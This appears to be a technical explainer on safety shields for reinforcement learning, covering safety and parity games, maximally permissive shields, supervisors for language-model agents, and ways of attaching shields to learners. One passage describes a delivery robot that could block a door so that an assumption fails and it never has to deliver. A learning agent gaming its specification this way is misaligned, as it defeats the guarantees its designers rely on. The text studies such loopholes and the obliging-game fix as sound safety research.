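At 20 metres per second, with *A* = *B* = 1 metre per second squared and *T* = 1 second, the train needs 241 metres before it may accelerate. If the brakes may be weaker than their nominal rating, and the shield can assume a braking rate of only 0.5, the distance rises to 461.5 metres. If measurements show that the rate is at least 0.9, it falls to 265.5 metres, and the same proof covers all three cases.

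Because measurements are noisy, each new bound has a small probability of being wrong. The system deducts this probability from a fixed safety budget and stops tightening the bounds when the budget runs out. The agent may choose which measurements to combine, but must do so without seeing their values. Otherwise it could discard the unfavourable ones and obtain an overly optimistic bound.

Feng and colleagues prove that the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 minus the budget. The proof assumes a "compatible" environment, meaning that it follows the expert's equations for some values of the unknowns and its measurement noise has the stated distribution. An unknown can also be a function, such as the slope of a track that varies with position, provided it changes no faster than a known rate.

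In four simulated case studies, no shielded agent crashed during training or testing. Unshielded agents crashed an average of about 94 to 987 times during training, depending on the task. The simulations matched the experts' equations, so the absence of crashes is evidence that the proofs and software are sound, but not that the equations describe real trains or aircraft.

In the experiments, using measurements to adapt the shield recovered some of the performance lost with fixed bounds. A train carrying goods over a hill earned an average return of 8.3 without a shield, 7.0 with the adaptive shield and 5.5 with a fixed-bound shield. In another task, a robot had to find a bridge across a river at night. With fixed bounds it never learned to cross, but with the adaptive shield it learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank to the bridge. Shielding added at most 15%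 to the training time.

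## Solving the game between agent and environment

Once the builder has an automaton for the requirement and an abstraction of the environment, an algorithm can compute which actions to permit. It treats the run as a game that the agent must win against every move the abstraction allows.

### The product game

Alshiekh and colleagues write each position of the game as a pair (*q*, *m*) of a state of the requirement's automaton and a state of the abstraction. For the hot-water tank, *q* records how long the valve must still keep its setting, and *m* records the water level. In each round the environment picks a label *l*, such as a water level, and the agent answers with an action *a*. Both automata then read (*l*, *a*) and move, each by its own transition function:

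(*q*, *m*) → (δ₁(*q*, (*l*, *a*)), δ₂(*m*, (*l*, *a*)))

This is the product game, so called because it can have as many positions as the product of the two state counts.

The order of moves within a round affects how a controller can follow a rule. For example, one traffic-light rule requires both roads to have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. A controller that reads the sensor before it sets the lights can easily follow this rule, but one that has to set the lights first can follow it only by showing red on both roads all the time.

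In Alshiekh and colleagues' game, the environment moves first, so the agent sees the current observation before it acts. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the drone chooses a direction first, and the wind then determines where it ends up. Both games alternate between observations and actions, differing only in where a round begins. A builder can use either order, as long as the agent in the model never sees a signal earlier than the real agent will. In the explanations below, the agent moves first.

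### Working backwards from failure

The algorithm collects the states from which the environment can force a violation. It assumes that every state has at least one action and every action has at least one possible reply.

```
Losing := all unsafe states
repeat
    New := all states s outside Losing such that,
           for every action a available in s,
           some reply of the environment leads into Losing
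    Losing := Losing ∪ New
until New is empty

Winning := all states outside Losing
for every state s in Winning:
    Permitted(s) := all actions a such that
                    every reply of the environment leads into Winning
```

The loop ends because there are finitely many states and every round except the last adds at least one.

To see that the result is correct, take a state that the algorithm added in round 5. Whatever the agent does there, the environment has a reply that leads to an unsafe state or to a state added in an earlier round. The same holds in the next state, so the environment can force a violation within five steps. A state that the algorithm never added must have an action for which every reply leads outside the losing set, because otherwise the last round would have added it. The agent can take that action, reach another such state, and repeat this forever.

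A faster version avoids scanning all states in every round. For each state, it counts the actions that have no known reply leading into the losing set. When a state enters the losing set, the algorithm goes through the transitions that lead into it and crosses off the actions they belong to. A state whose count drops to zero enters the losing set too. The algorithm handles each transition once, so the running time is linear in the size of the graph.

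### The water tank, solved by hand

Alshiekh and colleagues write the tank's requirement as four conditions that must all hold:

- G(*level* > 0)
- G(*level* < 100)
- G((*open* ∧ X *close*) → (XX *close* ∧ XXX *close*))
- G((*close* ∧ X *open*) → (XX *open* ∧ XXX *open*))

Under the third condition, a valve that is open in one second and closed in the next must stay closed for two more seconds, or three in total. Under the fourth, a valve that has just opened must likewise stay open for three seconds in total.

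Their product game has 602 states after they merge all violations into one error state and all departures from the model into one paradise state. A slightly simplified version, in which the level is a whole number of litres, is small enough to solve by hand. The agent sets the valve for the coming second, and the environment then picks the flows. Given the tank's flow rates, the level rises by 0, 1 or 2 litres if the valve is open, and stays the same or falls by 1 litre if it is closed. The valve is open or closed, and must keep its setting for two, one or zero more seconds. With 99 safe levels, these six valve situations give 594 states without a violation.

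The algorithm starts with the levels 0 and 100 or more as unsafe and proceeds as follows:

- **Round 1** adds the states in which the valve must stay open and the level is 98 or 99, because two more litres would fill the tank. It also adds those in which the valve must stay closed and the level is 1. Since the valve may be bound for one second or for two, this makes six states.
- **Round 2** adds the states in which the valve must stay open for two more seconds and the level is 96 or 97. One second later the level could be 98 or 99 with another second to go. For the same reason it adds the state in which the valve must stay closed for two more seconds and the level is 2.
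- **Round 3** adds nothing. For example, if the valve is closed and free to move at 94 litres, opening it could lead to a losing state, but the agent can leave it closed.

Only nine of the 594 states are losing, and in all of them the valve is stuck. The permitted actions follow from these nine states. When the valve is free to move, the rules are:

| Valve now | The agent may switch it | The agent may leave it |
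|---|---|---|
| closed | at 93 litres or less, since 93 + 3 × 2 = 99 | at 2 litres or more, since 2 − 1 = 1 |
| open | at 4 litres or more, since 4 − 3 × 1 = 1 | at 97 litres or less, since 97 + 2 = 99 |

The middle column lists the two limits that Alshiekh and colleagues report. The right-hand column shows that the shield must sometimes forbid doing nothing, since the agent has to open the valve at 1 litre and close it at 98 litres. The limits never forbid both choices in the same state.

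### Why a shield cannot permit more

The list of permitted actions is maximally permissive, which means that no other safe list permits an action that this one forbids. The proof has two halves:

- An agent that takes only permitted actions never leaves the winning region, so it never violates the requirement. This holds whether it chooses at random, with a neural network or by a rule that depends on the whole history.
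- If an action is not permitted, some reply to it leads to a losing state. From there the environment can force a violation whatever the agent does next. So no strategy that guarantees safety ever takes this action.

The list therefore allows every safe strategy and no unsafe one. It depends only on the current game state, so the shield needs no further record of the past.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove a version of this for environments that involve chance. For any action the shield blocks, they construct another MDP that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, and in which every move the abstraction allows has a positive probability. If the agent took the blocked action in this MDP, it would face some risk of a violation, however it behaved afterwards. The shield has to block the action because the agent could be in this MDP.

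"Maximally permissive" is thus relative to the model, and a more precise model may let the same algorithm permit more.

### Supervisors and tasks that can always be finished

Control engineers reached a similar result through supervisory control theory. *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) compares this theory with the reactive synthesis developed by computer scientists. It likens Ramadge and Wonham's supervisor, which can only disable controllable events, to a parent who can take options away but cannot make things happen. A shield that gives a learner a list of permitted actions has much the same role.

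Their example is a coffee machine. Pressing the button is uncontrollable, but grinding, brewing and pouring are controllable. The machine may follow either of two recipes: grind once and brew twice, or grind twice and brew three times. After the button press, the supervisor allows only grinding. After one grind, it allows both grinding and brewing, so the machine can pick either recipe. After two grinds, it allows only brewing. If grinding were uncontrollable, no supervisor could enforce the recipes, because it couldn't stop the machine from grinding a third time.

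If safety were the only requirement, the designer could disable every controllable event, and if that failed, no other supervisor would work either. But the coffee machine would then never make coffee, so Ramadge and Wonham add a second requirement, called non-blockingness. The designer marks the states in which a task is complete, such as the idle coffee machine. From every state that the supervised plant can reach, some sequence of allowed events must lead to a marked state.

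Non-blockingness means that the plant can always finish, though it may never do so. No LTL formula can express this property, because a formula is true or false of a single trace, while whether the plant can finish depends on the other traces that branch off from it.

Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, compute such a supervisor for language-model agents and treat the results of tool calls as uncontrollable. Their algorithm starts with all states that are not forbidden and alternates between two removals until neither changes anything:

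- It removes every state from which an uncontrollable event leads out of the remaining set.
- It removes every state from which no sequence of events inside the remaining set leads to a finished state.

Suppose a refund agent can send a payment request to a bank, and the bank may respond by permanently locking the account. A locked account breaks no safety rule, but the agent can no longer finish its task, so the second removal deletes that state. An uncontrollable event now leads from the state "request sent" out of the set, so the first removal deletes "request sent" as well. The supervisor must therefore forbid the request. Gu and Zhu also count handing the task to a human as a way to finish. If the agent can still do that when the account is locked, both states remain.

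To see why the result is maximally permissive, suppose two sets of states each contain no forbidden state, cannot be left through an uncontrollable event, and allow the task to be finished from every state inside. Their union has the same properties, so there is a largest such set, and the algorithm never removes any of its states. The states that any safe, non-blocking supervisor lets the plant reach also form such a set, so they all lie inside the largest one.

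The maximally permissive supervisor doesn't always hinder the agent least. Gu and Zhu show that when a language-model agent responds to a refusal by trying again, this supervisor can cause far more refusals in total than a stricter one.

### Winning conditions for runs that never end

A safety game cannot express a requirement such as "the drone keeps returning to its charging station", because no finite trace violates it. Three winning conditions on infinite plays cover such cases:

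- A **Büchi condition** requires the play to visit a given set of states infinitely often.
- A **co-Büchi condition** requires the play to visit a given set of states only finitely often.
- A **parity condition** gives every state a whole number, called its priority. The agent wins if the largest priority that occurs infinitely often is even.

Some works use the smallest priority instead, including the competition report by Jacobs and colleagues, but the two conventions are equivalent.

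Giving the charging station priority 2 and all other states priority 1 expresses the Büchi condition for the station. Suppose states in which the motor overheats instead have priority 3. If the motor keeps overheating forever, the drone loses however often it recharges, because a higher priority that recurs forever overrides any lower one. If the overheating eventually stops, the outcome depends only on whether the drone keeps returning to the station.

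Every LTL requirement can be turned into a parity game. In the usual method, which Jacobs and colleagues describe, an algorithm first translates the formula into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton. This automaton may have several possible next states for the same input, and it accepts a trace if at least one sequence of choices meets its acceptance condition. A second algorithm converts it into a deterministic parity automaton, whose size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The two players then play on this deterministic automaton, the environment choosing inputs and the agent choosing outputs.

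The second step is necessary because a nondeterministic automaton may have to guess the future. For the formula F G ¬*alarm*, which requires alarms to stop eventually, it can guess when the last alarm has passed and then check that no more follow. This works for a complete trace, but in a game the environment could wait for the guess and then trigger another alarm. A deterministic automaton avoids the guess by moving to a state with priority 1 at each alarm and to a state with priority 0 otherwise.

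*Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) builds on Zielonka's algorithm, which handles one priority at a time, starting with the highest. If the highest priority is even, the algorithm finds the set *A* of states from which the agent can force a visit to a state with that priority, and then solves the smaller game without *A*.

If the environment wins nowhere in the smaller game, the agent wins everywhere in the full one. Each time the play enters *A*, the agent forces a visit to the highest priority. If the play eventually stays outside *A*, the agent wins with its strategy for the smaller game.

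If the environment wins from some states of the smaller game, it also wins from them in the full game, because the agent has no move from them into *A*. The algorithm removes these states and all others from which the environment can force the play into them, then solves the remaining game. When the highest priority is odd, the two players swap roles.

The winner of a parity game needs no memory of earlier moves and can make the same choice each time the game returns to a given state. For an LTL requirement, the automaton's states already record everything relevant about the past, so a controller can run the automaton alongside the system and look up its next output in a table.

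### Assumptions, guarantees and the GR(1) fragment

Many systems, like the drone in turbulent wind, can meet their requirements only under an assumption about the environment. Ehlers and colleagues assume, for one specification of the coffee machine, that nobody presses the button while the machine is running. Without this assumption, a second press could require grinding in a step where the first press forbids it.

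The fragment of LTL known as GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1", consists of requirements in this assumption-guarantee form. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues describe it in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*. Its central part is the condition

(G F *a*₁ ∧ … ∧ G F *a*ₘ) → (G F *g*₁ ∧ … ∧ G F *g*ₙ)

If every assumption *a*ᵢ holds infinitely often, every guarantee *g*ⱼ must hold infinitely often too. Safety rules for either player go into the game graph as limits on that player's moves.

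The algorithm lets the agent pursue the guarantees in turn, returning to *g*₁ after *g*ₙ. On the way to *g*ⱼ, the agent must always be able either to move closer to *g*ⱼ or to keep the play in a region where some assumption *a*ᵢ is false. If the play stays in that region forever, the assumption fails and the agent does not have to meet the guarantees. If *a*ᵢ becomes true, the agent must get closer to *g*ⱼ. This method avoids the computationally demanding translation of a general LTL formula into a deterministic automaton.

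Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues used it to synthesize an arbiter for ARM's AMBA bus, which several components of a chip share. A component that keeps requesting the bus must eventually get it. In the form above, this means the component has no unanswered request infinitely often. The arbiter can pass the bus on only when the device at the other end signals that it is ready. A device that never did so would block every component, so the specification assumes that the ready signal comes infinitely often. It also assumes that a component that has locked the bus eventually releases it.

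An agent can satisfy a specification of the form "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold" by making an assumption false. For example, a delivery robot that may assume a door opens infinitely often could park against the door so that it never opens, and would then never have to deliver anything. *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* (2020) considers the same problem for supervisors of plants that run forever. It reduces their synthesis to "obliging games", in which the agent must also leave the environment able to satisfy its assumptions, so the robot would lose by blocking the door.

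### Why liveness has no maximally permissive strategy

For a safety requirement, the builder can permit every safe action and let the agent choose among them. This doesn't work for a liveness requirement, as an example with two states shows. In the state Waiting, the agent can either wait, which keeps it there, or deliver, which moves it permanently to the state Delivered. The requirement is that the agent eventually delivers.

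A shield that guarantees delivery must forbid waiting at some point, say after 10 waits, because otherwise the agent could wait forever. A shield that permits an 11th wait and forbids the 12th is more permissive and still guarantees delivery, and it can be relaxed in the same way. Ehlers and colleagues give a slightly larger example in which the strategies become ever more permissive. In the limit, they forbid nothing and the guarantee is lost.

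Safety requirements don't have this problem, because every violation shows up in a finite part of the trace. Combining safe permissions can't allow a violation, because a violation requires a step out of the winning region and none of the permissions allows such a step. Non-blockingness also avoids the problem, but only because it is a weaker requirement. In the example, a non-blocking supervisor can let the agent wait forever, since the agent could still deliver at any time.

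### Strategy templates

Anand and colleagues address this by describing a whole family of winning strategies without fixing a number of waits. Their strategy template puts three kinds of conditions on the edges of the game graph, which represent moves:

- The play must never take an **unsafe edge**.
- It may take a **co-live edge** only finitely often.
- A **live group** is a set of edges. If the play visits the starting point of any of these edges infinitely often, it must also take at least one edge of the group infinitely often.

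In the two-state example, the move from Waiting to Delivered forms a live group by itself. The template therefore allows an agent to wait any finite number of times before delivering, but not to wait forever.

For a safety game, the template consists only of the unsafe edges that lead out of the winning region, so it is maximally permissive. A Büchi game also needs live groups. The algorithm starts from the goal states and adds all states from which every path leads to them. The agent's moves into this set from outside form a live group. The algorithm then adds the states where the agent has such a move or where the environment can only move into the set, and repeats these steps until the set covers the winning region. For all these games, computing a template takes the same worst-case time as computing a single strategy with the standard algorithm.

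Templates for Büchi games can leave out some winning strategies. Suppose a robot has to visit a depot infinitely often. From the hall it can go there directly or through a corridor, where a guard either lets it pass or sends it back to the hall. The template requires the robot to take the direct way infinitely often if it is in the hall infinitely often. The robot could instead try the corridor first and go directly only after the guard has sent it back. This strategy always wins, but it violates the template if the guard lets the robot through every time. Anand and colleagues note that earlier templates by Baier and colleagues capture every winning strategy. But those templates are more complicated, take more computation, and lose many solutions when a builder combines several requirements.

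The simpler templates make it easy to adapt a strategy. If the robot can reach its goal through either of two doors, both moves belong to the same live group. When one door jams, the robot can use the other without solving the game again. To add a requirement, the builder computes a template for it and combines its conditions with the existing ones.

The combined conditions can conflict, for instance when every move from some state is either unsafe or co-live. The algorithm then also requires the play to eventually stop visiting that state, and recomputes the templates. This can miss solutions, but in tests on 1,400 games with several parity conditions, the algorithm found the complete winning region every time.

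A template also yields a concrete strategy. The agent drops all unsafe and co-live edges and, in each state, takes the remaining ones in rotation. A shield that leaves the choice to a learner cannot rely on this rotation. It also cannot detect when the learner neglects a live group, because no finite trace violates that condition. To enforce the condition, the shield must eventually force one of the group's edges, and the builder must decide how long the learner may wait first.

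## Attaching the shield to a reinforcement learner

Solving the safety game produces a table of the actions permitted in each game state. A builder can apply this table before or after the agent chooses an action. Pre-shielding gives the agent the permitted actions for the current state and has it choose among them. Post-shielding lets the agent choose any action, then replaces that action if the table doesn't permit it. Both keep the agent inside the same winning region, but they have different effects on what it learns.

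### Pre-shielding: masking the forbidden actions

With a pre-shield, each step of training runs as follows:

1. The shield reads the label of the current state, such as the water level in the hot-water tank, and looks up the permitted actions.
2. The agent picks one of them.
3. The environment executes the action and returns the next state and a reward.
4. The shield uses the chosen action to update its own state, for example how long the valve must keep its new setting.

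If the policy is a neural network, the list takes the form of an action mask. Suppose the network gives "north" a probability of 0.6, "east" 0.3 and "west" 0.1, and the shield forbids "north". The mask sets the first probability to zero and rescales the others to 0.75 and 0.25. (A language model can exclude forbidden tokens in the same way.)

The learning algorithm has to accept such a mask. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, masked versions exist for several common algorithms, including deep Q-learning and proximal policy optimization (PPO). Without a masked version, pre-shielding can be hard to add.

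The mask must also apply when the algorithm updates its estimates. Q-learning stores an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the return from taking action *a* in state *s*. After receiving reward *r* and reaching state *s*′, it moves this estimate towards

*r* + γ · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

where the maximum should range only over the actions *a*′ that the shield permits in *s*′. If it included forbidden actions, their initial estimates could make *s*′ look better than it is, and no experience would ever correct them, because the agent never takes those actions. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) therefore restricts both exploration and value updates to permitted actions.

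### Post-shielding: replacing a forbidden action

A post-shield sits between the agent and the environment. It passes permitted actions on unchanged and replaces each forbidden action with a permitted one. This works with any learning algorithm, and even with a policy that is no longer being trained.

The builder has to decide which action to substitute. In the water tank, forbidding one valve setting leaves only the other, but a drone that may not fly north could still have three directions left. In the basic construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield uses an arbitrary but fixed permitted action. They also propose letting the agent submit a ranking, such as "north, then east, then west", and having the shield execute the first permitted action. Other options are the action with the lowest risk, the one most similar to the agent's choice, and the one with the highest *Q* estimate.

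*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compares several replacement rules for a simulated car with cruise control. The agent had trained without the shield in the first four rows of the table and with a pre-shield in the last row.

| How the system picks a permitted action | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| at random | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| so as to minimize interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
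| so as to minimize cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| by the agent's own preference | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| agent trained with a pre-shield | 6,912 | not applicable |

The best replacement rule lowered the cost by 5% compared with random choice, but needed more interventions. Training with the shield lowered the cost by 39%, probably because an agent trained without corrections hasn't learned to drive well after one. This is only one example, but it suggests that a builder who can still retrain the agent with the shield should do so before refining the replacement rule. For finished agents, *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) describes choosing the best replacement as an open problem.

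### Which action gets the reward

Suppose a robot stands just south of a wall and proposes "north". The shield executes "east" instead, and the robot earns a reward of 1. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting this reward to "east", the action that produced it, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also advises learning from the executed action. The shield must therefore send the executed action to the learner.

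Replacing the learner's actions suits Q-learning, which can learn from actions that another program chose. PPO assumes that its own policy sampled the actions, so replacements can distort its updates. Pranger and Könighofer warn that post-shielding may bias the learning signal in this way.

The learner can also record something for "north", the action it proposed. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two options:

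- **A punishment.** The agent learns that "north" is a bad choice here without ever hitting the wall.
- **The same reward as for "east".** The agent then has no reason to avoid "north", which has in effect become another name for "east".

A ranking allows several such updates at once. If the agent ranks three actions and the shield forbids all of them, the agent can update its estimates for those three and for the action the shield executed.

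If the proposed action gets the same reward, the final policy may well propose "north" at the wall, and the robot will then crash without the shield. Punishment makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. A mask doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent has never tried the forbidden actions, so the network's scores for them depend only on what it learned about other actions. The shield therefore has to stay on after training with any of these methods.

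### When learning still converges

A shield changes the effects of the agent's choices. To determine whether the agent can still find a good policy, Alshiekh and colleagues treat the shield as part of the environment. They pair each state *s* of the MDP with each state *q* of the shield to form combined states (*s*, *q*). A pre-shield deletes the forbidden actions from each combined state. With a post-shield, a forbidden action stays available but has the same transition probabilities as the action that replaces it.

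In both cases the result is another ordinary MDP, so any algorithm that converges to an optimal policy on every ordinary MDP will also do so on this one. The policy is optimal only among those the shield allows, so it may receive less reward than the best unshielded policy.

The argument requires that the shield's corrections do not change over time. If the shield replaced "north" with "east" during the first half of training and with "west" during the second, the transition probabilities for "north" would change halfway. The shield may still choose corrections at random, as long as the probabilities stay fixed. It may also follow the agent's ranking of actions, because the whole ranking then counts as the agent's action.

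Shields that improve during training don't meet this condition while they are changing. Examples include the shields that Waga and colleagues infer from recorded runs and those in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which adapt to the data the learner generates. If such a shield eventually stops changing, the argument applies from then on to algorithms that converge from any starting point.

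The learner must also see the shield's state. Suppose the tank holds 50 litres and the agent chooses "close". If the valve opened one second ago, the shield keeps it open, but if it opened ten seconds ago, the valve closes. A learner that sees only the water level would find that the same action at the same level has different effects, and it could not observe why. For a simpler rule such as "never hit a wall", the robot's position may already determine which actions are safe, and then the learner needs no extra information.

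This argument applies only to learning algorithms that are known to converge. Q-learning with a table has a convergence proof, provided that it keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks its update steps at a suitable rate. Deep reinforcement learning methods, such as deep Q-networks and PPO with large neural networks, usually lack a comparable general proof. Their training can stall or settle on a poor policy, with or without a shield. The shield's safety guarantee doesn't depend on convergence.

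### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four simulated settings, all small by present standards.

In the grid-world experiments, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. In a 9 × 9 grid, it had to avoid walls and could not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The shield took 2 seconds to compute. In a 15 × 9 grid, it had to avoid walls and another robot that circled the centre, and the shield took 0.6 seconds. The agents used tabular Q-learning. Only unshielded agents received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster.

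How the shield was attached to the learner affected the results. In the larger grid, only the agent that submitted a ranking of three actions and received no punishment for corrections found the best path. Agents that submitted a single action or were punished for corrections settled on worse paths. In the smaller grid, an unshielded agent with a large penalty for violations never reached the maximum reward, but one without the large penalty did.

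In the driving experiment, a car had to circle a block clockwise without hitting a wall. A deep Q-network read the car's position and heading and chose among eight directions. The shield needed only to know on which side of the car a wall was less than 60 pixels away. Both the pre-shield and the post-shield took 2 seconds to compute. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, whereas a shielded car trained without punishments never crashed and learned faster.

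In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine collects divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield enforced this rule and also stopped the submarine from surfacing without divers when it had enough oxygen. It prevented all violations and left the agent's score about the same. The agent learned from images of the screen, but the shield read the depth, oxygen level and number of divers directly from the simulator. The experiment therefore shows that a shield can constrain a network that learns from pixels, but not that the shield can work from pixels. A robot with only a camera would need another program to extract those facts, and that program's errors would affect the shield's decisions.

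In the water tank example, the shield took less than a second to compute. All the agents found an optimal policy, with or without the shield, but the shielded ones needed much less time.

### TempestPy: shields as a Python library

For years, anyone who wanted to repeat such experiments had to write their own code to apply the shield to the learner. Tempest, which computes shields for environments that involve chance, is a command-line C++ program that outputs a table, while most reinforcement learning runs in Python. TempestPy, a library by Pranger and Könighofer, automates the connection between the two.

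The user supplies a model, a safety property and a limit on risk. A component called a shield factory computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training. One of two wrappers then connects the resulting shield to Gymnasium, a standard Python interface between learning algorithms and environments. The first wrapper provides a mask for algorithms that accept one. The second replaces forbidden actions and works with any algorithm. The user can choose as the replacement a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action, or the permitted action with the highest *Q* estimate.

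For the library's own grid worlds, a single function call also generates the model. These worlds can contain slippery tiles, controls that sometimes repeat an action, and other characters that pursue the agent or patrol. In other environments, the user must supply the model.

Pranger and Könighofer tested pre-shields with PPO in two such worlds and averaged the results over five runs. In one, the agent had to pass lava on tiles where it had a 10% chance of slipping. Agents shielded with risk limits of 1% and 0.1% earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In the other world, an opponent patrolled the grid. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent.

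### When a shield speeds up or slows down learning

A shield can speed up learning because the agent no longer has to discover by trial and error which actions end in disaster. That is why the delivery drone with a pursuer, in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learned much faster with a shield. Its reward combined a bonus for delivery, a penalty for each collision and a small penalty for each step. The hard part was avoiding the other drone. The pre-shield handled that, so PPO had to learn only the route. The unshielded drone eventually earned about as much reward, averaged over five runs.

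Masks can help even when their purpose isn't safety. In one task in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025), an agent chooses between "on" and "off" in each period, and legal limits restrict how often it may choose "off". The paper's masks permit "off" only if the forecast consumption is above a threshold. Without a mask, the agent had found no effective policy after a million steps. Such a mask encodes advice, though, and bad advice could exclude the best policy, whereas a maximally permissive shield excludes only policies that are unsafe in its model.

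Shielding can also slow learning. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives three reasons: an agent may learn something general from visiting unsafe states, a strict shield may keep it from exploring good routes, and replacing its actions can disrupt its updates. The article does not measure these effects separately. The experimental evidence is limited but consistent with the last two. A shield that tolerated no risk made a drone in the wind take a detour that earned less reward, and the grid-world robots that submitted only one action settled on worse paths.

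A shield that learns from data gets no new data about the actions it forbids. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore also considers letting the agent try some forbidden actions, which gives up some safety to improve the shield later.

A shield seems most likely to speed up learning when avoiding danger is the hard part of the task and the shield still permits the best routes. Most of the supporting experiments used small simulated worlds with accurate models.

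### Getting a learner to finish its task

None of these shields makes an agent eventually complete a task. To enforce such a liveness requirement, a shield must force an action at some point, and it cannot determine whether the agent would soon have taken that action anyway.

A shield can avoid forcing anything by blocking only the actions after which success becomes impossible. For example, it can stop a drone from using so much battery that it can no longer reach its destination. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that this is enough under certain assumptions, for instance if the agent always has a small probability of choosing a permitted action at random, because such an agent will eventually try everything the shield allows. But developers often switch off this random exploration after training, and then the argument no longer applies.

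#### Putting a price on interference

Another approach is to assign costs both to poor behaviour and to interventions, and to compute the shield that minimizes their weighted sum in the long run:

λ · (cost of interventions) + (1 − λ) · (cost of behaviour)

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the shield less likely to intervene. The simplest penalty for interference is 1 for each action the shield changes and 0 otherwise. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) uses traffic lights as an example.

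Researchers had already used a stochastic game to compute such shields in 2019. The players are the shield and the learned controller, which the researchers assume to be as unhelpful as possible. Chance determines which cars arrive. The penalty for behaviour is the difference between the numbers of cars waiting in the north–south and east–west directions. The shield for each junction was a table of 2,592 entries that took minutes to compute.

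In simulations with a trained neural controller, the shield intervened less than 10% of the time for most values of λ. When the penalty for intervening was very low, the shield overruled the controller so often that waiting times rose, because the shield's simple rule directed traffic worse than the controller. At λ = 0.4, the shield reduced waiting times even in the kind of traffic the controller had trained on. From λ = 0.5 upwards, it never intervened.

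Another controller worked well for half of a simulation and then left the main road on red permanently, bringing traffic to a standstill. The shield kept traffic flowing by changing only 20 actions. A liveness requirement such as "every direction eventually gets green" should exclude this kind of failure, but the shield optimized an average cost and did not enforce that requirement. The shield is also optimal only for a simplified model of the junction, so there is no guarantee about how it performs in real traffic.

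#### Raising the probability of overdue actions

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the STARs*, enforce liveness itself on policies that choose their actions at random with learned probabilities. Their shields, called STARs, build on strategy templates. At each step, the shield adjusts the policy's probabilities:

- It sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero.
- From an action allowed only finitely often, it subtracts *g* times the number of times the agent has already taken it.
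- To each action in a live group, it adds *g* times the number of chances to act on the group that the agent has passed up since it last did so.

The shield then rescales the results to sum to 1, removes any action with probability at or below a threshold θ, and rescales again. The "enforcement parameter" *g* controls how quickly the pressure grows.

For example, suppose the agent that can either wait or deliver has "deliver" as a live group, and its policy waits with probability 0.9 and delivers with probability 0.1. Let *g* = 0.1 and θ = 0.05. After *n* waits in a row, the probability of waiting again is 0.9/(1 + 0.1*n*). The agent delivers within four steps in about 62% of runs. After 170 waits, the probability of waiting falls to 0.05, so the shield removes that option and the agent must deliver. With *g* = 1, this happens after 17 waits. An operator can change *g* during a run, for example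 when a robot's battery is low and it needs to reach its charger soon.

Anand and colleagues prove that every run from the winning region meets the requirement, provided the shield has the correct graph of possible transitions, even without the transition probabilities. They also prove that if the agent can win from every state, small enough values of *g* and θ keep the discounted reward as close as desired to the original policy's. The same result for the average reward over an infinite run also requires that the graph let the agent keep moving between the rewarding states and the goal.

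In such a graph, a policy that gives every action some probability reaches the goal infinitely often with probability 1, even without a shield. But the visits may be extremely rare, so the shield's practical benefit is to make them more frequent. In 383 random grid worlds, Anand and colleagues compared STARs with simply adding more randomness to the policy. At a similar average reward, the robots with STARs visited the goal region much more often. Increasing *g* led to more visits but less reward, and the reward fell more steeply when the goal was far from the rewarding cells.

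They also computed shields for Overcooked-AI, a game in which two agents cook together. These shields required the agents to keep producing an additional kind of soup. The game graphs had between 68,000 and 2.2 million states, and computing the shields took up to about an hour.

Their last test was a simulated lunar lander. They trained a policy to land safely anywhere, then used a shield to steer it to a randomly placed helipad. Over 200 starting conditions, they compared three versions:

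| Version | Landings on the helipad | Average steps to land there |
|---|---|---|
| no shield | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| safety shield only | 31% | 8,082 |
| STARs | 87% | 4,650 |

The safety shield was designed to prevent the lander from leaving the area or landing off the pad, but it did nothing to bring the lander closer to the pad.

The proof doesn't cover this test because the lander often moves in ways the shield's model doesn't allow, which violates the soundness condition for abstractions. The lander's state has eight continuous dimensions, while the model was a 60 × 60 grid of positions that assumed each action moves the lander by exactly one cell. The 87% is therefore a measured success rate, and it depended on a well-chosen value of *g*.

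## Random, continuous and partly observed environments

The lunar lander often moved in ways its shield's model didn't allow, partly because its state has eight continuous dimensions and a safety game has only finitely many positions. Other tasks don't fit such a game because some risk is unavoidable, the sensors don't reveal the state, or several agents act at once. Researchers have adapted shields to all of these cases, but the adapted shields often guarantee less.

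### Limiting the probability of harm

When every useful action carries some risk, a shield can limit the risk rather than eliminate it. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* measures an action's risk as the probability of reaching an unsafe state within *h* steps if the agent takes the action and then acts to keep that probability as low as possible. A probabilistic shield permits the action if this risk is at most a limit ε.

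The horizon *h* is finite because a small risk repeated at every step makes failure almost certain in the long run. If a gust has a one-in-a-million chance at each step of causing a crash, a drone that flies forever will crash with probability 1. The builder can set *h* to the length of a mission or the expected battery life.

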